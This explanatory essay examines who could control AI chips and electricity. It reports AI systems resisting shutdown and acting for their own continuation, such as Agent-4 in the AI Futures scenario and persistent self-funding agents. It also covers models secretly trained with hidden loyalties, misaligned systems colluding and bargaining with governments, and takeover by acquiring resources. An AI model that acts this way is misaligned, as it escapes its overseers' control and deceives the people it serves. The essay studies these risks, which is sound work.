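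The simplest way for a leader to gain command of military AI would be to have it trained to obey the head of state rather than the law. It would then follow orders that human officers might refuse, such as an order to arrest the legislature. Someone with a large lead in hacking could instead disable or take over another country's systems.

Secret loyalties would be harder to notice. Suppose an executive at the leading AI company has a model trained to serve the executive's interests while behaving normally in tests. The company uses that model to help build and check its next one, and the model passes on the loyalty. After a few generations, the government buys the company's systems for its offices and army. The executive could then take command, even though nobody in the government had agreed to it. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though according to 80,000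 Hours these were basic and easy to detect. Auditors might find more sophisticated ones by studying the training data or a model's internal workings, if the company gave them access.

Many things would have to go wrong for such a coup to succeed. Armies have strong reasons to test their weapons, though rivalry between states could push them to deploy AI before they had tested it properly, and a few failures might be enough for a coup to succeed. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and a plotter who doubted the AI's loyalty might not dare to try. Even a successful coup would give the plotters only one country, which is a long way from making every important decision in the world.

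A small group planning a coup would benefit from controlling data centres, because whoever controls them decides how many AI workers can run, and for whom. But AI workers stop when their computers do, so anyone who could cut off the electricity to those data centres could stop the coup. A group that wanted to do without other people's cooperation would therefore still need to control the sites, or at least have the support of the people who did.

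### What the Apex merger adds

The 80,000 Hours profile warns of three processes that can strengthen one another: power grabs such as coups, growing economic inequality, and damage to people's understanding of events. A group that takes over a leading company can earn more money and control more information. It can spend the money on political influence, which makes a further power grab easier. People who lose reliable information find it harder to oppose power grabs or inequality. Their understanding can suffer even if nobody lies, because events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow, or because the AI advisers they rely on may favour the companies that built them.

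The profile illustrates this with an invented American company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Chinese competitors are only months behind, so the government puts all American AI development under a secret Oversight Council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers.

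Apex then wants to merge with another developer, Paradox AI. The combined company would control 60% of the compute that trains and runs AI in the United States. The president proposes to block the merger, but the council's economic models predict that doing so would let China overtake America and cause an economic collapse. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear persuasive arguments for it, usually from a cheaper version of an Apex or Paradox model. The president's proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives of the two companies could seize control openly, but they don't need to because their systems already draft and evaluate most decisions.

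In an economy like this, a share of compute is also a share of the workforce. If all the AI chips in the country could run 300 million AI workers, the merged company's 60% could run 180 million, more than the roughly 170 million people in the American labour force today. The company could decide which ministries, banks and newspapers got extra workers and which had to wait. Anyone who wanted to check its economic forecasts would have to use the remaining 40% of the chips, many of which would be busy with other work.

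However, Apex's control comes mainly from dependence and delegated management, not from compute alone. The president has the legal power to stop the merger but fails to use it because all the advice comes from systems that Apex built. An independent source of advice might have been enough to save the proposal, and the companies that ran the other 40% of the compute would have had strong reasons to provide one. The scenario works only if those companies are too weak, too far behind or too frightened of China to object. It is presented as a highly simplified illustration, and it is more useful for showing how the parts fit together than for judging how likely they are.

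### The intelligence curse

By the time of the merger, the government in the scenario gets most of its money from AI companies. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that this alone could lead a state to neglect its citizens. States build schools, roads and courts partly because educated and healthy people produce more and pay more tax. If AI does the work instead, the state gets little in return for investing in people, so it has less reason to pay for a human teacher, for example, even though parents may still prefer one.

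Drago and Laine compare AI to oil. Both take a lot of capital to develop, and a few companies and states usually control them. Both can also provide revenue that hardly depends on the population's skills. Political scientists call a country that lives off such revenue a rentier state, and the harm that often follows the resource curse. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for the point at which other governments start to get similar shares of their revenue from AI.

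Political scientists have tested part of this mechanism. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indonesian district of Blora, where people monitored their officials more closely when public money was presented as coming from taxes, but not when it was presented as a windfall. The national pattern also fits, since no dictatorship with a high income from oil and gas successfully became a democracy between 1960 and Ross's review. Some economists found that this link disappeared or reversed in data going back to 1800. Ross and a co-author replied that oil began to protect dictatorships only around 1980, after governments had taken over oil fields from foreign companies and could keep the profits.

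Oil changed how states behaved only once the states received the money. If AI companies instead keep most of their profits and pay little tax, the state could still depend on taxing its people, even though the companies no longer needed them. A government that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens would have more money to share with them, but it would also depend on them less.

Most of the oil evidence is about dictatorships that survived, so the comparison is much weaker for the old democracies among the countries that lead in AI. Some of the studies that Ross reviewed found that oil made democracies more stable, others found no effect, and others found harm only in certain conditions, such as in poorer countries. Ross notes that there are too few oil-rich democracies to be sure. Studies within the United States, Brazil and Argentina found that windfalls helped elected local politicians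 stay in office longer, which is a milder form of the same problem.

Norway is the best-known success. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and it put the proceeds into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse, citing Masi and Ricciuti (2019). *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared 12 oil countries with weighted averages of similar countries that had not made such discoveries. On average, democracy ended up 8% lower in the oil countries, but those that had been highly democratic beforehand did not suffer.

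The study is less reassuring than this suggests. The unharmed democracies were India and Colombia, and neither depends on oil as Saudi Arabia does. The main test also began when a country's rate of oil discoveries peaked, not when it first found oil. The timing matters because *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, a study of 36 countries, found that democracy scores were about nine percentage points above the trend fifteen years after oil production peaked. If states become more democratic as the oil runs out, that supports the idea of a curse and suggests that AI revenue could be worse, since it might never run out.

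Norwegian voters have kept control of a very valuable resource, but their state still needs them for other things. It gets most of its public revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs Norwegians as nurses, engineers, soldiers and police officers. Even a dictatorship that lives off oil needs people to guard the wells. No oil-rich democracy has yet been in the situation that Drago and Laine fear, in which the state does not need its people. Voters might then have no influence left except their vote, and Norway's experience does not show whether they could still keep control of the resource.

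Dictatorships provide some evidence of how people fare without the vote. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had the same ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* attributes such differences to the threat of rebellion. Oman's rulers faced this threat in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over. On this account, a ruler with loyal automated police would have less reason to provide welfare, because rebellion would be less of a threat.

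### Would a single holder be safer?

Concentrated control might also reduce some dangers, and 80,000 Hours takes this objection seriously. A developer with no competitors could spend more time making its AI safe. If one country held all the power, great powers could not go to war with each other. And if only one group had the most capable AI, terrorists could not use it to design a biological weapon.

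80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and better safety techniques could reduce the same dangers without giving anyone so much power. Some measures help with both problems, such as an audit for hidden objectives in an AI system, which could expose a secret loyalty to an executive as well as a goal that nobody intended. The profile also distinguishes a world in which one group already dominates from the struggle to get there. The benefits come only after somebody has won, but the prospect of losing everything could make each competitor take greater risks beforehand. In the Apex story, the government merges the American projects because it fears China, and the race with China continues.

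Despite these replies, the profile describes the overall effect on other AI risks as unclear and says that efforts to prevent concentration can backfire. Stricter government oversight of AI companies, for example, would make it harder for an executive to seize power but could make it easier for an official.

Others hope that whoever won would treat people well. A ruler who could never lose power would not need to jail critics, and AI might create enough wealth to make everyone rich at little cost to those in charge. Oman is evidence against this, since its rulers became generous when they felt threatened. A completely secure ruler might still be kind, but nobody could stop that ruler or a successor from changing course.

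The safety argument also assumes that the winner would control the AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argued that a person who used AI to seize a country would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the seizure and could not easily use other people to keep it in check, because the purpose of the plan was to do without them.

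## The view that AI systems will acquire the inputs for themselves

AI systems might also seek control of chips and electricity without any human directing them to. More compute and electricity would help with almost any goal, so a system could have reason to acquire them whatever its developers built it to do.

### Why almost any goal calls for more compute

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in 2008. He wrote that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would try to acquire resources and would resist anyone who tried to turn it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same means. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this idea to argue that AI systems might seek power on a catastrophic scale.

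*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Adam Bales, 2024) restates the argument step by step. AI systems come to outperform people at many tasks and eventually outnumber them, and people put them in charge of important economic and military systems. Some of these AI systems choose their actions to promote a goal, either because developers find such systems useful or because training happens to produce them. Money, computing and energy are useful for almost any goal, so the systems try to get more of them. They may well succeed, since people have already given them so much control. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that an AI system has the right goals, so people can't count on it to use what it gains for their benefit.

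How many resources an AI system would seek depends on its goal. Bales compares two stock-trading systems. One has to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade. The other has to make money, with no limit on how, when or how much. The first needs only a little computing power, while the second never finishes, so another data centre would always help. Bales calls goals like the second system's broadly scoped and regards it as an open question whether AI systems will have them. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, but points out that many systems with modest needs could together use up a great deal.

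### Would people lose what AI systems gain?

Most writing on AI takeover tries to show that AI systems could gain a lot of power. Bales asks whether people would then lose theirs, and finds that the answer depends on the kind of power. Power over someone is the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't, so one party's gain can directly be another's loss. Power to do something can grow for several parties at once. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich and can do more, and the cured patients can do more too.

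The instrumental argument is about the second kind. Chips and electricity let an AI system do more, which does not by itself take anything from anyone. If the system designs a cheaper solar panel and builds a new plant, people still have all the electricity they had before, but they have less if it outbids them for the output of an existing plant. People are therefore most likely to lose out when supply cannot grow quickly, as is the case today for both grid connections and the memory in AI chips.

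Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power: domination, where AI systems have illegitimate control over what people do; incapacitation, where people can no longer build decent lives; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. These don't always occur together. Humanity could be disenfranchised without being poor, for example, if people kept most of the Earth's resources and lived well on them while AI systems used the rest of the galaxy as they liked.

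An AI system might want to control people directly, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales thinks this would make sense only for a system within a narrow range of ability. A weak system couldn't do it, and a very strong one might gain nothing from human workers and have nothing to fear from human opponents. Force would also have to work better than paying people, and it risks retaliation, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

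Taking the inputs requires neither condition. A system seeking all the electricity it could get might leave people without enough even if it had no interest in them. Taking inputs is therefore a more direct route to human disempowerment than domination, but it depends heavily on the system having broadly scoped goals. Bales concludes that the case for expecting radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one accepts the assumptions of writers like Bostrom, but that the arguments for those assumptions are still speculative.

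### An agent that pays its own way

A much less capable system could still escape its dependence on a human sponsor. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe AI agents that earn enough to pay for their own operation. They give such an agent four defining properties:

- **Operational independence:** it works without real-time human supervision.
- **Resource autonomy:** it acquires and spends enough money and compute to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
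- **Persistence:** no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its methods when conditions change.

An agent could acquire these properties one at a time, so Qu and colleagues describe four levels. At Level 1, an agent uses tools and completes long tasks, but a sponsor pays its bills and can stop the program. At Level 2, it holds its own money and covers its costs, though whoever hosts it can still shut it down. Level 3 adds persistence, which requires new copies to start faster than others can remove existing ones. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies and code well enough to keep earning as markets and rules change.

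The threshold for Level 2 is a break-even condition. Over some period, such as a day or a week, the agent needs:

expected revenue ≥ cost of running the model + tools + cloud computing and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

Two figures that Qu and colleagues cite show how close this might be. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run. A different agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Suppose that a single agent had both this running cost and these earnings, and that everything else cost it $6 a day:

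Cost: (24 × $1) + $6 = $30 a day

Revenue: $200 ÷ 7 = $28.57 a day

The agent would lose $1.43 a day and eventually run out of money. It would make a profit if it could earn the same amount in 20 hours of work a day, which would cost $26. If the price of running the model fell by half, it would make $10.57 a day. But cheaper models would also let more agents write blog posts, which could reduce what each one earned.

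An agent that broke even could keep running, but it would be very far from controlling the supply of anything. Saving $10.57 a day, it would need about eight million years to accumulate the $31.2 billion that OpenAI's data centre at Abilene cost. A million copies could do it in eight years, but they would need buyers for two billion blog posts a week.

Much of the money that AI agents earn might also go to people. Qu and colleagues consider three arrangements for an agent that makes copies of itself. Each copy could keep what it earns, all of them could share a wallet with the developer, or each could pay the developer a kind of tax on its surplus. They expect the shared wallet and the tax to appear first, because developers profit from them. The shared wallet also lets the developer restrain the agents by withdrawing the funds, while a developer who only collects a tax has much less control.

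These agents would not have to be misaligned. Qu and colleagues assume that the developer sets the main goal, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and that the agent never changes it. The problem arises when the agent carries on after the developer has lost interest or wants it to stop. An agent that pursues revenue might also find that spam and fraud earn more than honest work.

Qu and colleagues accept that agents still struggle with long tasks, because early mistakes build up, and that an agent that updates itself can break things that used to work. They think these problems will delay self-funding agents but not prevent them, since an agent needs only one profitable niche, and perhaps only some of the time.

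### When several AI systems compete

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario that describes AI systems powerful enough to bargain with governments. It changes two things about the forecasting group's earlier *AI 2027*. Three American companies are within about a month of one another in AI development, instead of one dominating, and a misaligned AI system resists when its developer tries to shut it down.

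That system is Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. Chinese hackers steal a copy, and it forms a secret alliance with Deep-2, the misaligned system that in practice runs China's leading AI company. After tests, the American government concludes that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, and the president orders its shutdown. Copies survive abroad, but they have little compute.

Agent-4 gets more by offering its services to governments, which run it in their own data centres, so it doesn't need to own any. It tells leaders in dozens of countries that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and that they will fall hopelessly behind without its help. The United States counters by offering 15% of its AI compute to countries that let inspectors into their large data centres. Many accept, but more than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin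 to use Agent-4. The American offer would leave them dependent on the United States, and they would rather run a system they don't fully trust on chips they own. As tensions rise, many of them put Agent-4 in charge of weapons.

In December 2027 Iranian drones attack an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war, so they propose a deal to Elara-3, the leading American system, which is aligned. They will leave Earth alone if Deep-2 gets 50% of space and Agent-4 gets 25%, with Elara-3 managing the other 25% for the United States and its allies. The White House agrees, while other governments sign a public arms control treaty without knowing about the division of space.

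Both agreements depend on control of compute. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute so that nobody can train a stronger system. Factories then make new chips that run only Consensus-1, an AI system that the other three designed to enforce the treaty and the secret deal. By the end of 2028 it runs on most of the world's AI chips. People eventually settle other galaxies and live very well, but they have permanently lost three-quarters of space.

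Shortly before the crisis, the two misaligned systems put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, yet they end up with 75% of space. In the scenario, this happens because Elara-3 and the people it represents would accept a smaller share to avoid mass death and the risk of losing everything. A more reckless American government might have refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, finds the story a bit too fast and too optimistic, and suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that a world war might have followed. The main author also thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed, and made it hold largely because that was easier to model.

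The scenario assumes very fast AI progress, although the group thinks events could unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035. It assumes that alignment is somewhat easier than in *AI 2027*, that the American government is more competent, and that AI systems are more persuasive. It also assumes that inspectors can recognise Agent-4 on other people's servers, which the group considers highly uncertain, and that engineers have already done much of the work on hardware that can verify what a chip is running.

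The ending depends most on two further assumptions. The first is that Agent-4 and Deep-2 want enormous resources but care little about Earth, which makes a deal possible. If they had wanted the Earth's chips and power plants, people would have had to give up far more in a deal. The second is that the three systems can build a fourth that all of them trust to enforce their bargain, even though the scenario begins with human developers failing to make an AI system do what they want. Without that enforcer, each side would have reason to break the deal as soon as it was strong enough.

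### Can an AI system own anything?

Agent-4 relies on governments that own the hardware and could turn it off, at least at first. An AI system that owned its chips would be in a stronger position, but existing law treats AI systems as the property of the companies that make them. If an agent made money, its owner could take that money.

An AI system might not need to be a legal person if it could run a company. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company as its only member, write an agreement that binds it to follow an AI system's decisions, and then withdraw. The company could still own chips, sign leases and go to court, with no human member left to overrule the software. Whether this would work depends on state law. Under a model statute that a number of states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 days without members.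 Bayern reads the statute as allowing the company's own agreement to override that rule, but courts might well disagree.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against AI personhood, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would both ban it and bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies. A ban on personhood alone does not prevent Bayern's arrangement, because the company is the legal person and the AI system only makes the company's decisions.

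Legal ownership matters less for some assets. Anyone who has the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, whatever their legal status. An AI system could therefore save money without legal recognition, but to build a large data centre it would still need a person or company to hold the land.

Lawmakers could require every agent to have a human owner. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explores this idea through a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, for agents that run on blockchains. The standard also requires an heir, so that the agent does not keep running unsupervised after its owner dies. In the story, the rule eventually fails because an agent meets it with an owner who exists only on paper. A real owner who did whatever the agent advised would also defeat the rule's purpose.

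Others want to give AI systems a limited legal status so that victims can sue the system itself. At present, victims sue the people behind it. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide proceed against a chatbot's developers. Such lawsuits get harder if an agent has been changing itself for years and nobody can say who is responsible for what it does now. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could treat such an agent as a defendant that courts can fine and that must carry insurance, without giving it anything like human rights. They also warn that developers could profit from harm and then blame the agent for it, so they would keep those developers liable too.

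*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further, proposing that AI systems should own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the compute they need to exist, and that this right should be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. If courts could never take an AI system's compute, they would lose one of the few penalties that might affect it. People don't have such a strong right to their homes, which a bank can repossess.

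### The case that property would keep the peace

The most developed argument for AI property rights is about human safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damage, as corporations already can. They argue that trade would then give misaligned AI systems a reason not to fight.

They start with a game in which people and an AI system can each attack or leave the other alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one does, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking earns more points whatever the other side does, so both attack, even though both would have scored higher if neither had. They argue that existing law makes this worse, because a company has strong reason to shut down or retrain an AI system with the wrong goals, so the system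 has little to lose by attacking.

A right not to be shut down wouldn't solve the problem, because people would lose something every time they honoured it, and an AI system would expect them to withdraw it one day. Contracts are different because both sides gain. For example, an AI system might repeatedly design vaccines in return for compute. If each trade is worth 3 points to each side, then after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 points they could have gained by attacking. Neither side then wants to end the relationship, unless it expects the other to attack first.

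This calculation treats a trade far in the future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and say that discounting would generally just require more trades. But that is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000 points (3 ÷ 0.001), and attacking is better. The same happens if the relationship has a 0.1% chance of ending before each new trade. Their argument can still work if trades are very frequent or very valuable, but repeating the game does not guarantee peace.

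Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today, and Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace. But Bales cites a study which found that although trade between two countries made war between them less likely, trade with many other countries could make it more likely, because the two then depended less on each other. AI systems that could trade with millions of other AI systems might depend little on people.

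People would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep trade going even though AI systems can copy themselves, as long as the chips needed to run the copies are scarce. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI system could pay them to maintain its servers and save its compute for more valuable work.

If electricity were scarce instead, the argument would fail, because people need energy too. A home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month takes about 30 a day, enough to run a 1.4-kilowatt AI chip for 21 hours. An AI system would gain from supplying that home only if the people in it did more useful work each day than the chip could do in those 21 hours. Otherwise, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, it would have an incentive to take over electricity production and leave people without any. They hope that a system clever enough to be dangerous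 could also build fusion reactors, so that electricity would stop being the main constraint.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues for the same property and contract rights on economic grounds. It presents them as groundwork for sharing in growth on the scale of a new Industrial Revolution. This argument also depends on what people would still own or could still sell.

### The objection that ownership would speed accumulation

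An AI system with property rights could buy more compute, use it to earn more money, and spend that money on still more compute, or on weapons or political influence. At present, even an AI system that nobody supervises earns its profits for a human owner, which is why Davidson expects people to keep the income from an automated economy. If AI systems could own what they earned, some of that income would no longer go to people.

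Salib and Goldstein reply to this objection that rights would make little difference to weak systems, which people could still control, or to overwhelmingly strong ones, which could take what they wanted anyway. They see the danger in a system between the two that uses its property to become overwhelmingly strong. But they argue that even this system would stay peaceful for as long as it would lose more than it gained by fighting.

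In their own example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. But if the AI side's growing wealth raised its chance of winning to 90%, it could expect 72% from a war, and people only 8%. A peaceful deal would still be better for both, but people could get at most 28% from it, so trade might prevent a war and still leave people with less and less.

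To limit this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI system could lose its property if it improved its own abilities without human oversight or invested in weapons or political influence, and it might have to record what it used its compute for. They would also deny AI systems any right to reproduce or to keep their activities private. None of these rules would limit how many chips or power plants an AI system could own.

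They would rather grant the rights too early than too late, so that AI systems learn to expect cooperation before they are strong enough to attack. They accept that the rights might be hard to withdraw, but think people would unite to do so if AI systems did something frightening enough. But by then, the AI systems might own some of the data centres and power plants that people relied on.

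## The view that human institutions will keep the inputs under control

Anyone who wants to build a data centre, including an AI system that acts through a company, needs permits, a grid connection and courts that enforce contracts. People currently issue the permits, approve the connections and run the courts. Sceptics of the takeover and concentration scenarios expect this to continue. They think those scenarios assume that laws, voters and rival firms will offer no resistance. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers on AGI describe it as an "alkahest", the alchemists' universal solvent, that will dissolve human institutions.

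### Capability without power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, is the best-known statement of the sceptical view. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society profoundly but gradually, as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did. First someone develops a model, then someone builds a product with it, then users learn to work with the product, and finally organisations and laws adapt. A better model does little to speed up the last two steps. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

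Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to modify its environment. An AI system that can design a better chip is capable, but it has no power over chip production unless someone lets it place orders with a factory. Many AI safety researchers assume that very capable systems will acquire power, so they try to give those systems the right goals. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather stop capable systems from acquiring power.

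They accept the gradual disempowerment argument that a firm cannot have a person approve every AI decision, because the reviewer would end up approving decisions without checking them, or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival. But there are many options between reviewing everything and trusting the system completely. Engineers can give a system only the access its task requires, have it stop automatically when it crosses set limits, make its actions reversible and audit it afterwards.

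An AI agent might buy electricity for a data centre a thousand times a day. If a person spent three minutes checking each purchase, the checks would take 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for about six people. If the agent could buy freely from approved sellers below a price limit, and had to ask about only 1% of purchases, the checks would take half an hour. The firm would keep nearly all of the speed of automated buying, so a rival would gain little by removing the limits. The agent also could not buy a power plant, however clever it was, because nobody would have given it the authority to.

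This is a good answer to the claim that competition forces owners to give up control, but it works less well against slow drift in the agent's choices. If the agent gradually came to favour sellers run by other AI systems, every purchase could stay within the limits, and only an audit of the whole pattern of purchases would reveal the change.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect markets to encourage companies to keep AI systems under control, since expensive mistakes are bad for business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. But crashes are easy to see and to blame on a company. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast them with the harms of social media, which are much harder to trace to a product and have been slow to draw a response from regulators. The harms from an economy that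 gradually stopped serving people would probably be more like those of social media.

### How the premises have aged

The prediction of slow economic change has held up fairly well. Kapoor and Narayanan note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that even the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepts it. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

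Kapoor and Narayanan's premises about capability have held up less well. In September 2025 they restated their case in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading developers and do a growing share of the research. In May 2026, after Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900, Kapoor and Narayanan criticised how Google had presented the experiment. But they agreed that agents could now work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

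Their 2025 essay also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI systems have since beaten expert persuaders in experiments. These results don't quite disprove the prediction, because persuaders in such experiments usually try to get people to change an opinion or give to charity, which does little harm to their interests.

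Kapoor and Narayanan argue that better AI doesn't undermine their main point, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. For example, a system that rewrites its own code still needs a building permit for a new data center. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also disputes the point about slow adoption. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, so it matters little if most people are cautious. The two sides cite very different figures for doctors. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Kapoor and Narayanan cite a survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Both figures could be right, since a second opinion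 is only one way to use a chatbot in clinical work.

A few organisations matter far more than the average doctor for control of chips and electricity. The AI Futures Project singles out AI developers, the government and the military. Developers face little regulation and are very good at using their own products. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four developers in 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan leave military AI out of their analysis, so they say little about an AI-enabled coup.

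Adoption can also speed up suddenly. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason for longer before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched models automatically, and AI as Normal Technology reports that use of thinking models rose dramatically. A cloud company could similarly hand its customers' purchasing decisions to AI by changing a default setting.

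The AI Futures Project expects limits on access to work only while AI is close to human ability. A company that gave a very capable AI system a narrow job would still need to know whether the system was on its side, just as an intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to worry about whether its employees are enemy spies. Kapoor and Narayanan regard deception by AI as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, which no agency can do with a spy, and they can use other AI systems to help. If those methods remain effective as models improve, limits on access could work for much longer than the AI Futures Project expects.

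### Who loses when power concentrates

No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%, according to 80,000 Hours. Anyone who tried to take control of most of the world's chips and electricity would therefore start with far fewer resources than their potential opponents combined.

Many of those opponents would be powerful. A cloud company that tried to corner the supply of AI chips would threaten other cloud companies, the developers that rent from it, ministers who don't want to depend on it and households that compete with it for electricity. Most chief executives would lose too, because only one could win. In a democracy, the losers can fight back through courts, elections and the press.

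80,000 Hours takes this argument seriously, although it still considers extreme concentration likely enough to be very concerning. It adds that the gains from automating AI research may be small, so that no developer gets far ahead. Competition could also give ordinary customers AI almost as good as what insiders have. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the most advanced AI was at most a few months ahead of what was publicly available. A gap that small makes it hard for one company to keep dangerous abilities to itself, although it also makes their spread hard to prevent.

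However, people who would eventually lose from concentration can profit from it now. A farmer gets a good price for land, a county gets tax revenue, and a developer gets cheap computing in return for a long contract. Each might prefer that nobody made such deals, but anyone who refused alone would lose the money, and the data centre would go to the next county.

Kapoor and Narayanan count the concentration of power among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology, and they want powerful AI to be widely available partly for that reason. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", and they don't claim that power will stay distributed whatever people do. Someone could accept most of their argument and still expect power to concentrate because people fail to follow the prescription.

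### What opposition to data centres has achieved

The campaigns against data centres are the best current evidence of whether voters can control an input. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls the fight a test of democratic accountability. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium* (2026) counts more than 300 data centre bills in the United States.

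In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill to stop new permits for data centres above 20 megawatts for a year, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Instead of acting on the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower measure, Executive Order No. 62, on 14 July.

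The order pauses the state's discretionary environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until the state has studied the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. It exempts data centres that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education, among other uses.

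Raising the threshold from 20 to 50 megawatts probably made little difference to the biggest projects. According to the bill's sponsor in the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 28 large data centres were waiting for a grid connection, with a combined demand of 9,682 megawatts, or about 346 megawatts each on average.

New York also gave up little by pausing, because it had almost no data centres (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). By May the state had requests for nearly 12 gigawatts of new connections, according to the order, as cited in DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Data centres in the Texas queue had requested roughly 35 times as much, and the grid operator there kept processing projects during the governor's audit.

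Local decisions have had mixed results. In Orangetown, a suburb of New York City, DataBank wanted to add 15 megawatts to a site that would stay below 50 in total, so the order did not apply. After months of protest, the town's planning board still voted unanimously for a deeper environmental review, which slowed the project but did not reject it, the Rockland County Business Journal reported. Stream plans a much larger, 500-megawatt data centre near the land of the Tonawanda Seneca. In early December the tribe and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were fighting it in court, and the state had not yet decided whether the order covered it, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*.

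Data centre construction has continued to grow nationally. Spending reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, passing $100 billion for the first time, according to Census Bureau figures listed by AIAIAI.FYI. It might have been higher without the opposition, but so far the protests have done more to change where and when companies build than to limit how much they build.

### The power to set who pays

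Regulators can also decide how much of the cost data centres pay. The New York bill would have told the state's utility regulator to create separate electricity and water rates for them, according to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* The governor's order instead gave officials 60 days to open a proceeding on how large data centres affect the grid. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* notes that the order's approach to allocating costs could influence later state laws and rules.

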